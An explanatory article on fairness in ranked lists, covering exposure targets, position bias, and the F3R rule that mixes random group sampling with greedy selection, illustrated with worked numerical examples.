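# Fairness and quality in ranking: group sampling, greedy selection and the parameter that mixes them

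## Two ways to fill a ranked list

A ranking system puts a collection of items in order for someone to look through. Search engines rank web pages, shops rank products, job boards rank applicants for employers, and recommender systems pick out films or restaurants that a user never asked for by name. The operator has to consider both the users, who want the best items first, and the people behind the items, such as sellers or applicants, who want to be seen but have few places near the top of the list to fill.

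One simple method serves both sides by filling the list one place at a time. The operator first decides what share of attention each group of items should get. For each place, the system either takes the best item available or draws a group at random in proportion to those shares and takes the best item from that group. A single probability sets how often it does each. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia, 2025) describes a method of this kind, called F3R, for sites that recommend several items together.

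### Items, scores and groups

An item is anything the system can put in the list, and a slot is one place in the list. Each item has a relevance score, a number that estimates how well it suits the user or the search. Scores can often be read directly as probabilities. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), for example, a job applicant's score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers making that search would find the applicant relevant. Nobody observes that percentage directly, so operators typically estimate it with machine-learned models, a practice called learning to rank (*LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, 2025). The estimates are often based on click-through rates, according to the survey *Fair ranking* (Patro and colleagues, 2022).

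A group is a set of items that share a producer, a popularity tier, a country of origin or a protected attribute such as an applicant's sex. In their experiments, Rio and colleagues grouped films and restaurants by popularity, and phone accessories by the producer's country.

### Why sorting by score is the standard rule

The usual way to order a list is to sort it by score, highest first. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, call this the probability ranking principle, and *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) describes it as "by far the most common way of computing a ranking".

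Suppose a person reads from the top and stops at a point the system cannot predict. If the list is sorted by probability of relevance, the items above that point are the ones most likely to be relevant, so no other order would give the person more relevant items on average. Sorting is also best if each slot has a weight for how often people look at it, and the quality of the list is the sum of score times weight. Take two items with scores s₁ > s₂ and two slots with weights w₁ > w₂. Putting the higher-scoring item in the higher-weighted slot, rather than the other way round, raises the sum by (s₁ − s₂)(w₁ − w₂), which is positive. The sorted list is therefore the only one that cannot be improved by swapping two items.

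The argument needs some assumptions. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain conditions. The main problem he identified is that it treats each document independently of the rest. Three near-identical phone cases may all score highly, but a shopper who has seen the first gains little from the third. Uncertainty in the scores is a separate problem. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, accept that sorting serves users well when the estimates are unbiased and certain, but argue that it is unfair to candidates whose merit estimates are uncertain.

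### What a slot is worth

People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, which is called position bias. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) also describes a harsher effect, selection bias, in which an item below the last displayed slot gets no attention because users cannot see it. A common model of clicking multiplies the chance that a user looks at a slot by the chance that the item in it is relevant.

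Position bias is hard to measure because operators put their better items at the top, so click counts reflect both an item's position and its quality. *In Google we trust*, an early eye-tracking experiment by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, found that college students strongly favoured higher links even when their abstracts were less relevant. Showing items in random order separates the two effects more cleanly. The travel site Expedia did this with hotels in about 30% of a large sample of searches from 2012 and 2013, and *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) used those searches to isolate the effect of position. In a typical list of 26 hotels, moving one from the middle to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, about 40% of the average click rate of 4.39%. Its chance of a booking rose by about 38% of the average booking rate, which was only 0.27%.

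Some hotels gained almost nothing from a higher slot, while others gained about twice the average. Cheaper hotels and generally popular ones gained most. Two groups with the same exposure may therefore end up with quite different sales. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, used the same Expedia experiment and found that position affects which hotels people inspect but not what they buy after inspecting.

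"Bias" may also be the wrong word. In the model of *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), rank carries information about relevance and users know it, so starting at the top is rational. If that is right, how much the top slot attracts users depends partly on how the operator builds the list. If the operator starts placing items there for reasons other than relevance, users might come to trust that slot less.

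Software that reads lists on people's behalf also shows position effects. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three AI models, since superseded, shop from a grid of eight products in shuffled positions. All three favoured the top row but preferred different columns, and telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models chose options near the start of the list more often as the list grew, although the correct answers were spread evenly through it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports significant positional bias when language models compare résumés in pairs or in fours, although they were broadly good at picking the stronger candidate.

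Exposure is the attention an item or group receives, and two ways of measuring it are common. Rio and colleagues define a group's exposure as its share of all the items the system recommends over a session. This suits a bundle, where a user sees a handful of items together and their order matters little. Singh and Joachims instead weight each slot by the fraction of users who look at it, then add up the weights of the group's slots. The choice of measure can determine whether a list looks fair.

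### How a small score gap becomes a large exposure gap

Singh and Joachims illustrate the problem with six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. The men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. They use a standard formula, 1/log(1 + j), for the attention that position j gets. With base-2 logarithms, the first position has a weight of 1.

| Position | Applicant | Score | Weight of position |
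|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average score is 0.76, about 4% below the men's 0.79, but their average exposure is 0.39, which is 45% below the men's 0.71. The men get 64.5% of the total exposure and the women 35.5%. Singh and Joachims say the women get 30% less exposure. Their formula does not produce that figure, though it is close to the gap between the two shares, 29 percentage points. Counted by slots, the list is even, with three places for each group, but if the employer's screen showed only the first three names, all three would be men.

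Sorting uses only the order of the scores, so an item that leads the next by 0.01 gets the same slot, with the same weight, as one that leads by 0.50. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) point out more generally, in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, that a ranking can turn a small difference in the value of two items into a large difference in what their producers earn from them.

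Swapping the first man and the first woman raises the women's share of exposure from 35.5% to 52.7%. It lowers the quality of the list, measured as the sum of score times weight, by 0.03 × 0.57, or about 0.017 out of 2.58, a loss of 0.7%. In a version of the example with slightly higher scores, Singh and Joachims computed the best way to give both groups exactly equal average exposure and found that their quality measure fell from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or 0.4%. The loss is this small only because the scores are so close. When they cut the women's scores to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same requirement produced the same ordering, which put a nearly irrelevant applicant in roughly every second place and greatly reduced quality.

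Places near the top of a ranking are valuable enough that regulators intervene over them. In July 2026 the European Commission found, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, that Google Search breaks the EU's Digital Markets Act by ranking its parent company's own services, including comparison shopping and flight booking, more favourably than others. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine was €460 million. The case concerns a company favouring itself rather than uneven exposure between groups, but both are disputes over who gets the top places.

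### Expected and realised exposure

A fixed list has to put one of two equally relevant items first. Diaz and colleagues conclude that a system which always returns the same order will always give some items more exposure than others of the same relevance. They propose varying the order randomly between requests and judging the system by its expected exposure, which is the average over the random draws. Realised exposure is what a particular list, or a session of many lists, delivered.

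An item's realised exposure can differ from its expected exposure. If two equally good items compete for one slot and the system tosses a fair coin each time a user arrives, each item's expected exposure is one half. On any single visit, however, one item gets all the exposure and the other gets none. After ten visits, the split is exactly five to five only about a quarter of the time, and it is seven to three or worse about a third of the time. After a thousand visits, each item's share will be between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time.

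*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (2021) distinguishes ex ante fairness, which is a property of the procedure that selects the outcome, from ex post fairness, which is a property of the outcome alone. The coin is fair ex ante on every toss but approaches ex post fairness only over many tosses. This hardly matters for a shop that shows the same products to thousands of people a day. It matters more for an applicant whom one employer considers only once, because no later toss can make up for a bad one.

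### The two rules and a running example

The greedy rule fills each slot with the item that adds most to the quality of the list, whatever its group. If quality is the sum of the scores, this is the same as sorting. Greedy selection differs from sorting when items affect one another's value. In the bundles of Rio and colleagues, for example, quality also depends on how well the items go together, so the best next item depends on what the bundle already holds.

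The group-sampling rule also needs an exposure target for each group, written ρ, which is the share of exposure the group should receive. The targets add up to 1. For each slot, the system draws a group at random, with probabilities equal to the targets, and takes the best remaining item in that group. Items from the same group therefore still appear from best to worst.

The system mixes the two rules by making one extra random draw before filling each slot. With probability ε, the mixing probability, it uses the greedy rule; otherwise it uses group sampling. Setting ε to 0 gives pure group sampling, setting it to 1 gives the pure greedy rule, and values in between shift the balance between fairness and quality.

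In a small numerical example, a page has four slots to fill from eight items, which belong to two groups with equal targets. Quality is the total score of the four chosen items, and a group's exposure is its share of the slots.

| Group | Scores | Exposure target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 | one half |
| B | 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 | one half |

The greedy rule picks the items scoring 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, in that order. The lowest-scoring item in A scores higher than the best in B, so the list includes nothing from B. Its quality is 0.95 + 0.92 + 0.90 + 0.88 = 3.65, the highest that any four of these items can reach. Since the greedy rule involves no chance, group A will fill all four slots again for every later user with the same scores.

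## Setting the exposure targets

In the running example, groups A and B each had a target of one half. In practice, the operator has to justify the targets, decide what counts as exposure and specify how far below its target a group may fall.

### Where the shares come from

Rio and colleagues let the operator set the targets. A group's share of exposure could reflect the number of products it offers, a contract with a paying producer, a legal requirement or a judgement about which producers deserve more attention. Other researchers have proposed basing targets on merit and need. These approaches can produce very different targets. Suppose a shop sells 80 imported phone accessories with an average relevance score of 0.60, and 20 domestic ones with an average of 0.30.

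| Basis | Domestic group's share | Target for imported | Target for domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 ÷ number of groups | 50% | 50% |
| Legal quota (say 30%) | the figure in the law | 70% | 30% |
| Catalogue | its items ÷ all items | 80% | 20% |
| Merit | its total relevance ÷ all relevance | 89% | 11% |

Equal shares need no data and give a neglected group a large boost. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li and Hong, 2026) describes them as a way to compensate historically disadvantaged groups. But the effect depends heavily on where the operator draws the group boundaries. In the paper's experiments, the 20% of providers with the most past exposure formed a head group, the next 60% a middle group and the last 20% a tail group, and each group had a target of one third of exposure. If a system met those targets, the average provider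 in either the head or the tail group would get three times as much exposure as the average middle provider.

A catalogue target gives every item the same exposure on average, whichever group it belongs to. Singh and Joachims call this demographic parity:

total exposure of A ÷ number of items in A = total exposure of B ÷ number of items in B

The operator can set each group's exposure target in proportion to its number of items without trusting any relevance score, but this target ignores relevance. Singh and Joachims point out that if every relevant item is in one group and the other group keeps growing, the quality of the list approaches zero. A seller could also raise its group's target by listing the same phone case in ten colours, so the operator would need rules about what counts as a separate item.

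Under a merit target, exposure is proportional to relevance. Singh and Joachims call this the disparate treatment constraint:

average exposure of A ÷ average relevance of A = average exposure of B ÷ average relevance of B

In the example of six job applicants, the women's scores add up to 2.28 out of a total of 4.65, so their target is 49.0% of the exposure. Sorting by score gives them 35.5%, so an employer who believes that exposure should be proportional to merit has a reason to depart from the sorted list.

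Merit targets depend on relevance scores, which can be biased. Singh and Joachims note that the women's slightly lower scores could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, a problem they do not try to solve. In the film data of Rio and colleagues, the system that estimated relevance generally gave popular films higher scores, so a merit target would tend to give those films more exposure too. Some merit targets are also impossible to meet. In the version of the example where the women's scores are close to zero, their merit share is 2.4%, but even in the last three places they would get 35.5% of the exposure. Singh and Joachims suggest adding candidates from outside the two groups, or more from the stronger one.

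Their third condition, disparate impact, concerns clicks, again modelled as exposure times relevance:

average click rate of A ÷ average relevance of A = average click rate of B ÷ average relevance of B

If all the items in a group are equally relevant, relevance cancels out and the condition becomes demographic parity again. The two differ when relevance varies within a group, because a group whose best items hold its best slots gets more clicks from the same exposure. An operator who wants equal impact therefore has to estimate the clicks that a set of targets would produce and adjust the targets, instead of looking up a share in advance. Singh and Joachims tried all three conditions on news articles from two sources. Quality fell least under the merit condition, which the sorted list already nearly met, and most under demographic parity.

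Some exposure targets come from outside the ranking system, through paid listings or legal quotas. A contract usually specifies a number of listings, which the operator converts into a share. If a producer buys 5,000 listings in a month when the site expects to fill 100,000 slots, its target is 5%. If traffic doubles, the same target gives it 10,000 listings. Contracts set targets without debate about merit, but they favour producers with money. Because the targets add up to 100%, every paid share leaves less for other producers.

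A quota is usually a minimum for one group, such as domestic products, so the operator still has to divide the remaining exposure among the other groups. The operator also has to allow for the tolerance, τ, which is the largest accepted shortfall as a fraction of the target. If the legal minimum is 30% and the operator uses that as the target, a tolerance of 10% means the group could end up with only 27%. The operator would have to set the target at one third to allow for that shortfall.

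### Targets based on what providers need

*Equity vs. Equality* argues that equal exposure does not bring equal benefit. A new brand may mainly want people to see it, while an established one wants sales. The paper gives each provider a value for being looked at (vₑ), a value for a sale (v_b) and an expected gain (y). One look at an item with relevance r is worth vₑ + r × v_b on average. The system tries to make each provider's total gain the same multiple of its expected gain. Setting vₑ to 1, v_b to 0 and y to the provider's average relevance gives the merit rule.

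The paper tested the idea on four sets of online reviews. On musical instruments, an existing method called FairCo had an unfairness score of 4,020 with fair exposure as its target and 0.285 with fair gains. The paper's own algorithm, EquityRank, scored 0.499 in its basic version and 0.101 in a slower one, so most of the improvement came from changing the target. Some improvement was inevitable because the score measures gains. A bigger limitation is that the simulation drew every provider's values at random. It shows that a system can serve different needs once they are known, but real sellers might report them inaccurately.

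The formula can also work against the brands it is meant to help. Suppose two brands sell items of relevance 0.5, value a sale at 100 and have the same expected gain. The new brand values a look at 100 and the established one at 10. Including the value of possible sales, each look is worth 150 to the new brand and 60 to the established one. Equal gains therefore require giving the established brand 2.5 times as much exposure, or 71% against 29%, even though the new brand values being seen more. The new brand could avoid this by negotiating a higher expected gain or by understating what a look is worth to it.

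*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), which studies platforms that match people with each other, argues that fair exposure keeps users active only when it happens to give them what they need to stay. An operator whose aim is to keep small sellers from leaving should probably measure how many leave, and treat any exposure target as a guess about how to prevent it.

### What to count

A list can meet a target under one way of counting exposure and miss it under another. In the running example, a page might show two items from A followed by two from B, with a target of one half for each group.

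| How exposure is counted | Weights of the four slots | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Slots filled | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50.0% |
| Weight 1/log₂(1 + j) for position j | 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 | 36.3% |
| Weight 1/j for position j | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 28.0% |

Ranking the items A, B, B, A raises B's share of exposure to 44.1% under the logarithmic weights. If the next user sees B, A, A, B, each group gets exactly half over the two pages.

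Counting slots is enough for a small bundle, but weighting them is better for a long page. The two formulas in the table give results eight percentage points apart for the same four items, so the choice of weights matters. Singh and Joachims use the logarithmic formula by default but suggest replacing it with weights estimated from an experiment on the site.

The operator also has to choose the period over which to count each group's slots. A four-slot page can only give a group a multiple of 25% of the slots, so it can't match a 10% target. Ten such pages have 40 slots, and four slots are exactly 10%. Counting over a whole session, as Rio and colleagues do, avoids the problem. For a service with no natural end, they suggest starting a new count after a fixed number of users.

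A session total can be balanced even when no single page is, for example when one user sees only A and the next sees only B. Totals can also hide that a group gets most of its exposure in searches where people rarely buy, so checking the main types of search separately is useful.

### Scoring a shortfall

Rio and colleagues score a session by its worst-served group. If ρ is a group's target and E is the share it actually received, the measure is

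F = 1 − max over groups of max(0, (ρ − E)/ρ)

The fraction is a group's shortfall relative to its target, and the inner maximum sets it to zero for any group that reached its target. Suppose popular, middling and niche films have targets of 60%, 30% and 10%, and receive 66%, 28% and 6%. The popular films have no shortfall, the middling films are short by 2/30, or about 7%, and the niche films are short by 4/10, or 40%, so F is 0.60.

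A session is within the tolerance if every group receives at least ρ(1 − τ), or equivalently if F is at least 1 − τ. With a tolerance of 10%, the niche films need at least 9% of the exposure, so this session fails. Rio and colleagues write the tolerance as ε, the letter they also use for the mixing probability. They also describe a tolerance that starts at about 2τ and shrinks to τ by the end of the session, which leaves more room for quality early in the session.

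In the running example, the greedy page has nothing from B, so F is 0. One item from B raises F to 0.5, and two raise it to 1 if exposure is counted in slots. Because the targets and the realised shares each add up to 1, F can equal 1 only if every group gets exactly its target.

When F is below 1, it limits shortfalls much more tightly than excesses. If every other group falls short by the full tolerance τ, a group with target ρ can receive as much as ρ + τ(1 − ρ). With a tolerance of 10%, a group with a target of 10% must get at least 9% but could get up to 19%. An operator who wants to prevent such an excess needs a separate upper limit. F also depends only on the group with the largest relative shortfall, so it is the same whether one group in a session is 40% short or five are.

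Li and Hong use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the differences across all providers. For the three film groups, it is 0.013. The sum covers every group, but the operator cannot tell from it whether any group is within tolerance.

### What a group target leaves open

A group can receive exactly its target exposure while most of that exposure goes to a few of its items. Suppose every user has the same scores in the running example and the system uses pure group sampling. B's best item appears unless all four draws go to A, so it is on 15 pages out of 16. The second-best appears only if B gets at least two draws, the third only if B gets at least three, and the last only if B gets all four.

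| Item in group B | Score | Chance of appearing on a page |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.80 | 94% |
| Second | 0.78 | 69% |
| Third | 0.76 | 31% |
| Last | 0.74 | 6% |

Within the group, the best item scores 8% higher than the last but gets 15 times the exposure. Group targets were supposed to solve this problem between groups, but it remains within them. Singh and Joachims found the same in their job example, where exposure within the men's group fell as steeply down the ranking under the merit condition as it had before. Scores that differ from user to user would spread exposure more widely, but only if users disagree about which items are best.

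*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much inequality in exposure lies between groups and how much lies within them, using the generalised entropy index from research on income inequality. In one version, s is a provider's exposure divided by the average exposure, and the index is the average of s × ln(s) across providers. It is zero when every provider gets the same exposure. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every provider received its group's average exposure, and the within-group part is the rest.

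If each of the eight items in the running example belongs to a different seller, the greedy rule gives an inequality index of 0.69. All of this inequality is between groups, since A's items always appear and B's never do. Pure group sampling lowers the index by more than half, to 0.27. The remaining inequality is all within groups, so a check on group shares alone would not detect it.

The study used data on 42 game publishers on Steam, 159 brands of video games and related products on Amazon, and 637 breweries on the review site BeerAdvocate. It started from two standard recommender systems, SASRec and LightGCN, and applied eight methods for making provider exposure fairer, tuned to keep roughly 90% of the original accuracy. In one Steam run that the study examined closely, SASRec gave 23 of the 42 publishers no exposure. The eight methods reduced that number to between 0 and 10. With LightGCN,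 a method called CPFair cut the index on Steam from 1.74 to 0.54.

When Li and colleagues grouped providers by catalogue size, most of the remaining inequality was usually within groups, especially on Steam and BeerAdvocate. When they grouped the same providers by the average number of interactions their items had received, the between-group part was often much larger, especially on Steam. The recommendations were identical under both groupings. An auditor who looked only at catalogue size could therefore find the groups fairly equal and miss a large gap between popular and unpopular providers.

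Two methods with similar total inequality can also differ in where that inequality lies. On the Amazon data with LightGCN, CPFair and a method called PMMF had similar scores (0.35 and 0.30) on a version of the index that emphasises the least-exposed providers. When providers were grouped by catalogue size, CPFair's remaining inequality was mainly within groups, while PMMF's was split more evenly within and between groups.

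The study's eight methods do not include the group-sampling rule, so it does not show how much within-group inequality that rule would leave on real data. The study also merged providers with fewer than ten items into a single artificial provider (614 breweries on BeerAdvocate), so it probably misses some inequality among the smallest providers.

A similar gap appears among users. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measured how recommendation quality varied between people, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equal and approaches 1 when a few have everything. In one test on films, it was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but 0.71 between individuals.

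The most direct remedy is to set exposure targets for producers as well as groups. After drawing a group, the system could draw a producer from it and take that producer's best item. The two sets of targets have to be compatible, though. With Li and Hong's head, middle and tail groups, equal exposure for every producer means group shares of 20%, 60% and 20%, so the groups can't also receive one third each. Individual producers also run out of suitable items sooner than groups do, and their exposure varies more by chance.

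## Running the group-sampling rule

Fair Randomized Round Robin (F3R) turns the operator's chosen targets into ranked lists. It draws the next group at random instead of having the groups take turns in a fixed order, as an ordinary round robin does. The rule is easiest to follow when the mixing probability ε is 0.

### Bundles for one user after another

Rio and colleagues wrote F3R for sites that recommend bundles, such as a phone with a case and a charger. F3R assembles a new bundle for each user from single items. Users arrive one at a time, so the site has to serve each bundle without knowing who will come next. Many other bundle systems choose among ready-made sets. Nguyen, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation*, tested four such systems on book lists, playlists and outfits.

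An ordinary recommender first picks out the M items most relevant to the user. F3R then chooses L of them, aiming for a high value of

Q = (1 − γ) × average relevance of the items + γ × average compatibility of the pairs

Compatibility is a number from 0 to 1 for each pair of items. Two films are compatible if they come from the same period and have similar genres, two restaurants if they are close together, and two phone accessories if customers who bought one also bought or viewed the other. The weight γ sets how much compatibility counts, and most experiments set it to one third.

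The rule chooses the first item on relevance alone, because that item has nothing to pair with. Each later item forms one more pair than the item before it, and the formula divides by the bundle's final size even while the bundle is incomplete, so compatibility counts for more as the bundle fills. When γ is one third, compatibility counts as much as relevance by the last slot.

A bundle must also be valid, meaning it has exactly L items and no more than a set number of each type. For phone accessories, the limit was one of each type, so a bundle could not contain two cases.

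Nguyen and colleagues split a bundle's exposure equally among its items. An average outfit has about four pieces and an average playlist has about 78 tracks, so if the two get the same exposure, each piece gets about 20 times as much as each track. F3R's bundles are all the same size, so splitting exposure equally amounts to counting slots.

### The rule, step by step

With ε at 0, F3R builds a bundle as follows.

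1. Put each candidate in its group's active set, which holds the items that the bundle could still take.
2. Start with an empty bundle.
3. Draw a group at random, with probabilities equal to the exposure targets.
4. For each item in that group's active set, work out the quality of the bundle with the item added. Add the item that gives the highest quality.
5. If the new item brings its type up to the limit, remove all items of that type from every group's active set.
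6. If the bundle has fewer than L items, go back to step 3. Otherwise, serve it.

The draw in step 3 needs only one random number between 0 and 1. If the targets are 60% for popular films, 30% for middling ones and 10% for niche ones, a number below 0.6 selects the popular group, a number from 0.6 to 0.9 selects the middling group, and a higher number selects the niche group.

Step 5 links the groups, because a pick from one group can use up another group's options. If the limit is one item per type and the first pick is a phone case from a South Korean brand, phone cases from Chinese, Japanese and American brands also leave the active sets.

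A programmer needs to fill two gaps in the published pseudocode. First, it never removes the chosen item from its active set. This is usually harmless, because adding the same item again leaves the bundle unchanged while any other item with a positive score would improve it, but removing the item explicitly is safer. Second, the pseudocode doesn't specify what to do when the drawn group's active set is empty.

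### The running example

The running example has four slots, equal targets and no type limits. Suppose the four draws are B, A, A, B. The system takes B's best item (0.80), then A's best (0.95), A's second (0.92) and B's second (0.78). The total is 3.45.

The number of B items on a page follows a binomial distribution with four trials and a probability of one half. The last column of the table gives B's share of exposure, calculated with the logarithmic position weights, if the site sorts the four items by score before showing them.

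| Items from B | Chance | Quality | B's share of slots | B's weighted share after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 3.65 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 3.57 | 25% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 3.45 | 50% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 3.29 | 75% | 61.0% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3.08 | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 3.43 | 50% | 39.3% |

The expected quality of 3.43 is 94% of the greedy rule's 3.65 and slightly below the 3.45 of a page with exactly two items from each group. Each extra item from B lowers quality by more than the last (0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and then 0.21), because it displaces a better item from A and comes from further down B's list. Pages with more than two B items therefore lose more quality than pages with fewer than two gain.

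### Why expected shares equal the targets

Rio and colleagues state that sampling from the targets meets them in expectation. They give no proof, but one is short. Let X be 1 if a particular slot goes to group k and 0 if it does not. The system draws group k for that slot with probability ρ, so the expected value of X is ρ. The expected number of slots for the group is the sum of these values over all L slots:

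expected share of slots = (ρ + ρ + … + ρ) ÷ L = Lρ ÷ L = ρ

The same sum works for a whole session, with the slots of all the users in place of L.

For position-weighted exposure, let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights of the slots, and suppose the system fills the slots in the order in which they appear on the page. Each slot still goes to group k with probability ρ, so

expected weighted share = (w₁ρ + w₂ρ + … + w_Lρ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_L) = ρ

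The weights cancel out, so the operator can deliver the right expected exposure without running an experiment to measure position bias, provided the weights depend only on position.

Relevance and compatibility do not appear in the proof either. They determine which of a group's items fills a slot, but not which group gets the slot. The result therefore holds separately for every user, every type of search and every position on the page. This prevents a site from meeting a group's target by showing its items only in searches where people rarely buy. It also means that a user who dislikes niche films will still get them in 10% of slots.

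The proof relies on the drawn group always having a valid item, and the weighted version also relies on the order of the page.

### Sorting the finished list

A web page may sort the chosen items again before showing them, perhaps because separate software sorts every list by score. Sorting doesn't add or remove items, so each group keeps the same number of slots and the first result still holds. The second fails because an item's position now depends on its score, and scores can differ between groups.

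In the running example, where all of A's items outscore B's, sorting gives B the top slot only if all four draws go to B. This happens on one page in 16, while B gets the bottom slot on 15 pages in 16. B still averages half the slots, but its expected weighted share falls from 50% to 39.3%, or to 32.8% with the steeper weights of 1/j. Singh and Joachims' example of six job applicants has the same problem, with the women in the bottom three places.

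Sorting helps a user who reads from the top. With the draws B, A, A, B, it raises the position-weighted sum of scores by about 3% but cuts B's weighted share from 55.9% to 36.3%. It does not improve Q, the quality measure of Rio and colleagues, because Q does not depend on the order of the bundle.

Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022), in *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, point out that a method could give a group the right number of places but always the last ones. To rule this out, they require that, once the higher places and each group's total are fixed, any two groups are equally likely to take the next two places in either order. Group sampling satisfies this condition. A page with two items from each group is as likely to come out B, B, A, A as A, A, B, B, whereas sorting always gives A, A, B, B.

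The simplest remedy is to show items in the order they were drawn. Shuffling the finished list also keeps the expected weighted shares at their targets, but it can put a group's weaker items above its stronger ones. An operator who wants to keep sorting could raise B's probability in the draw to about 61% to restore its weighted share to one half in this example. B would then fill about 61% of the slots, and the operator would have to adjust the probability whenever the scores changed.

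### When a group runs out of items

Even with ε at 0, the rule can miss its targets, mainly when a draw lands on a group that has no valid items left and another group has to fill the slot. In the running example, this can happen if the pool contains fewer than four items from B and the system gives A any slot that B cannot fill.

| B items in the pool | B's expected share of slots | Expected quality |
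|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 3.58 |
| 2 | 40.6% | 3.49 |
| 3 | 48.4% | 3.44 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 3.43 |

Two items from B are not enough, even though the rule draws B twice on an average page. On five pages in 16, it draws B three or four times, and B loses the slots beyond the second. Pages with fewer than two draws of B don't make up for the loss. Later pages don't either, because the probabilities in the draw stay the same however far behind B has fallen.

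Earlier ranking methods often assumed that every group had enough candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) make this assumption in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, which describes algorithms for LinkedIn's recruiter search, but acknowledge that it may not hold in practice. In F3R, type limits make a shortage more likely. If the limit is one item of each type, a group with 30 phone cases and two chargers can supply at most two items, and other groups' picks could use up both types. With this limit and a single type per item, a group with at least L different types in the pool can never run out, because earlier picks can use up at most L − 1 of them.

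Rio and colleagues found that F3R could miss its targets when ε was close to 0, especially on the restaurant and phone accessory datasets, the two with type limits. They attribute this to groups running out.

An operator can distinguish a shortage from bad luck by recording, for each slot, the group the system drew and the group the item came from. Bad luck affects both records in the same way, and its effect on the shares usually shrinks as the session goes on. In a shortage, the group's share of draws approaches its target, but its share of slots settles at a lower level. Breaking the records down by type of search would show where the shortage is.

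The system also needs a fallback for slots that a group cannot fill. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, faced this problem at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where they used a round robin to show a wider range of skin tones in beauty and fashion results. They suggest either skipping a group that has run out or merging the remaining items into broader groups of lighter and darker skin tones and alternating between those. Geyik and colleagues suggest using the group that is next best for fairness.

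The choice of fallback determines which groups gain from a shortage. If niche films run out and the system draws again, popular and middling films share the spare slots two to one, in line with their targets of 60% and 30%. If the system instead takes the best remaining item overall, most of the spare slots will probably go to popular films. Neither fallback makes up the exposure that niche films lose.

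A larger candidate pool deals with the cause. In the phone-accessory data, 142 of the 1,290 items came from South Korean brands. If the recommender treated all brands alike, a pool of 50 items would contain five or six of them on average, possibly with several of the same type. For 12-item bundles with a 25% target for South Korea, the rule draws that group six or more times in about 5% of bundles. A pool of 500 would contain about 55 South Korean items. Rio and colleagues report that enlarging the pool reduced the problem on this dataset, and F3R still took less than a hundredth of a second per user with 500 candidates.

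The extra candidates come from further down the recommender's list, so the slots the group regains may go to weaker items. In the table above, expected quality falls from 3.58 to 3.43 as B's share rises to its target. A larger pool can also improve a bundle by including items that go together better, so overall quality could rise or fall.

Many large sites fetch candidates in one stage and rank them in another, so the ranking stage cannot show anything the first stage left out. Silva and colleagues fetched extra candidates until every group had a minimum number or the search reached a limit set by response time. They then cut the pool back to its normal size by taking items from each group in turn. On Pinterest's home feed for new users, this raised by 63% the proportion of requests whose top results included every skin-tone range, with no significant effect on response time.

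Minimum scores can undo some of this benefit. Pinterest's round robin considered only images above a relevance threshold, and Silva and colleagues warn that such thresholds may exclude more of the groups that the scoring model ranks lower. An operator who adds a threshold should check how many items from each group score above it. If the catalogue has too few suitable items from a group, enlarging the pool won't help, and the operator has to find more items or lower the target.

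### An earlier use of the same draw

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, used random group draws to create rankings whose unfairness they could control, in order to test three fairness measures they had devised. Their generator splits an existing ranking into a protected group and everyone else, then builds a new ranking from the top. For each position, it takes the next person from the protected group with probability f, and otherwise the next person from the other group. When one group runs out, it adds the rest of the other group in order.

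The rule ranks the whole protected group last when f is 0 and first when f is 1. Yang and Stoyanovich generated lists of 1,000 items with 200, 500 or 800 in the protected group. The lists scored as fairest on all three measures when f matched the protected group's proportion of the list (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8).

With two groups, the generator draws the next group the same way F3R does, but it ranks every item, so f can change only the order of the list, not each group's share. With 200 protected items out of 1,000 and f at 0.5, the protected group runs out after about 400 positions, and the other group fills the remaining 600 or so. F3R stops after L items, so its probabilities control the shares until a group runs out. F3R also chooses the item that best suits the bundle so far, whereas the generator keeps each group in its original order.

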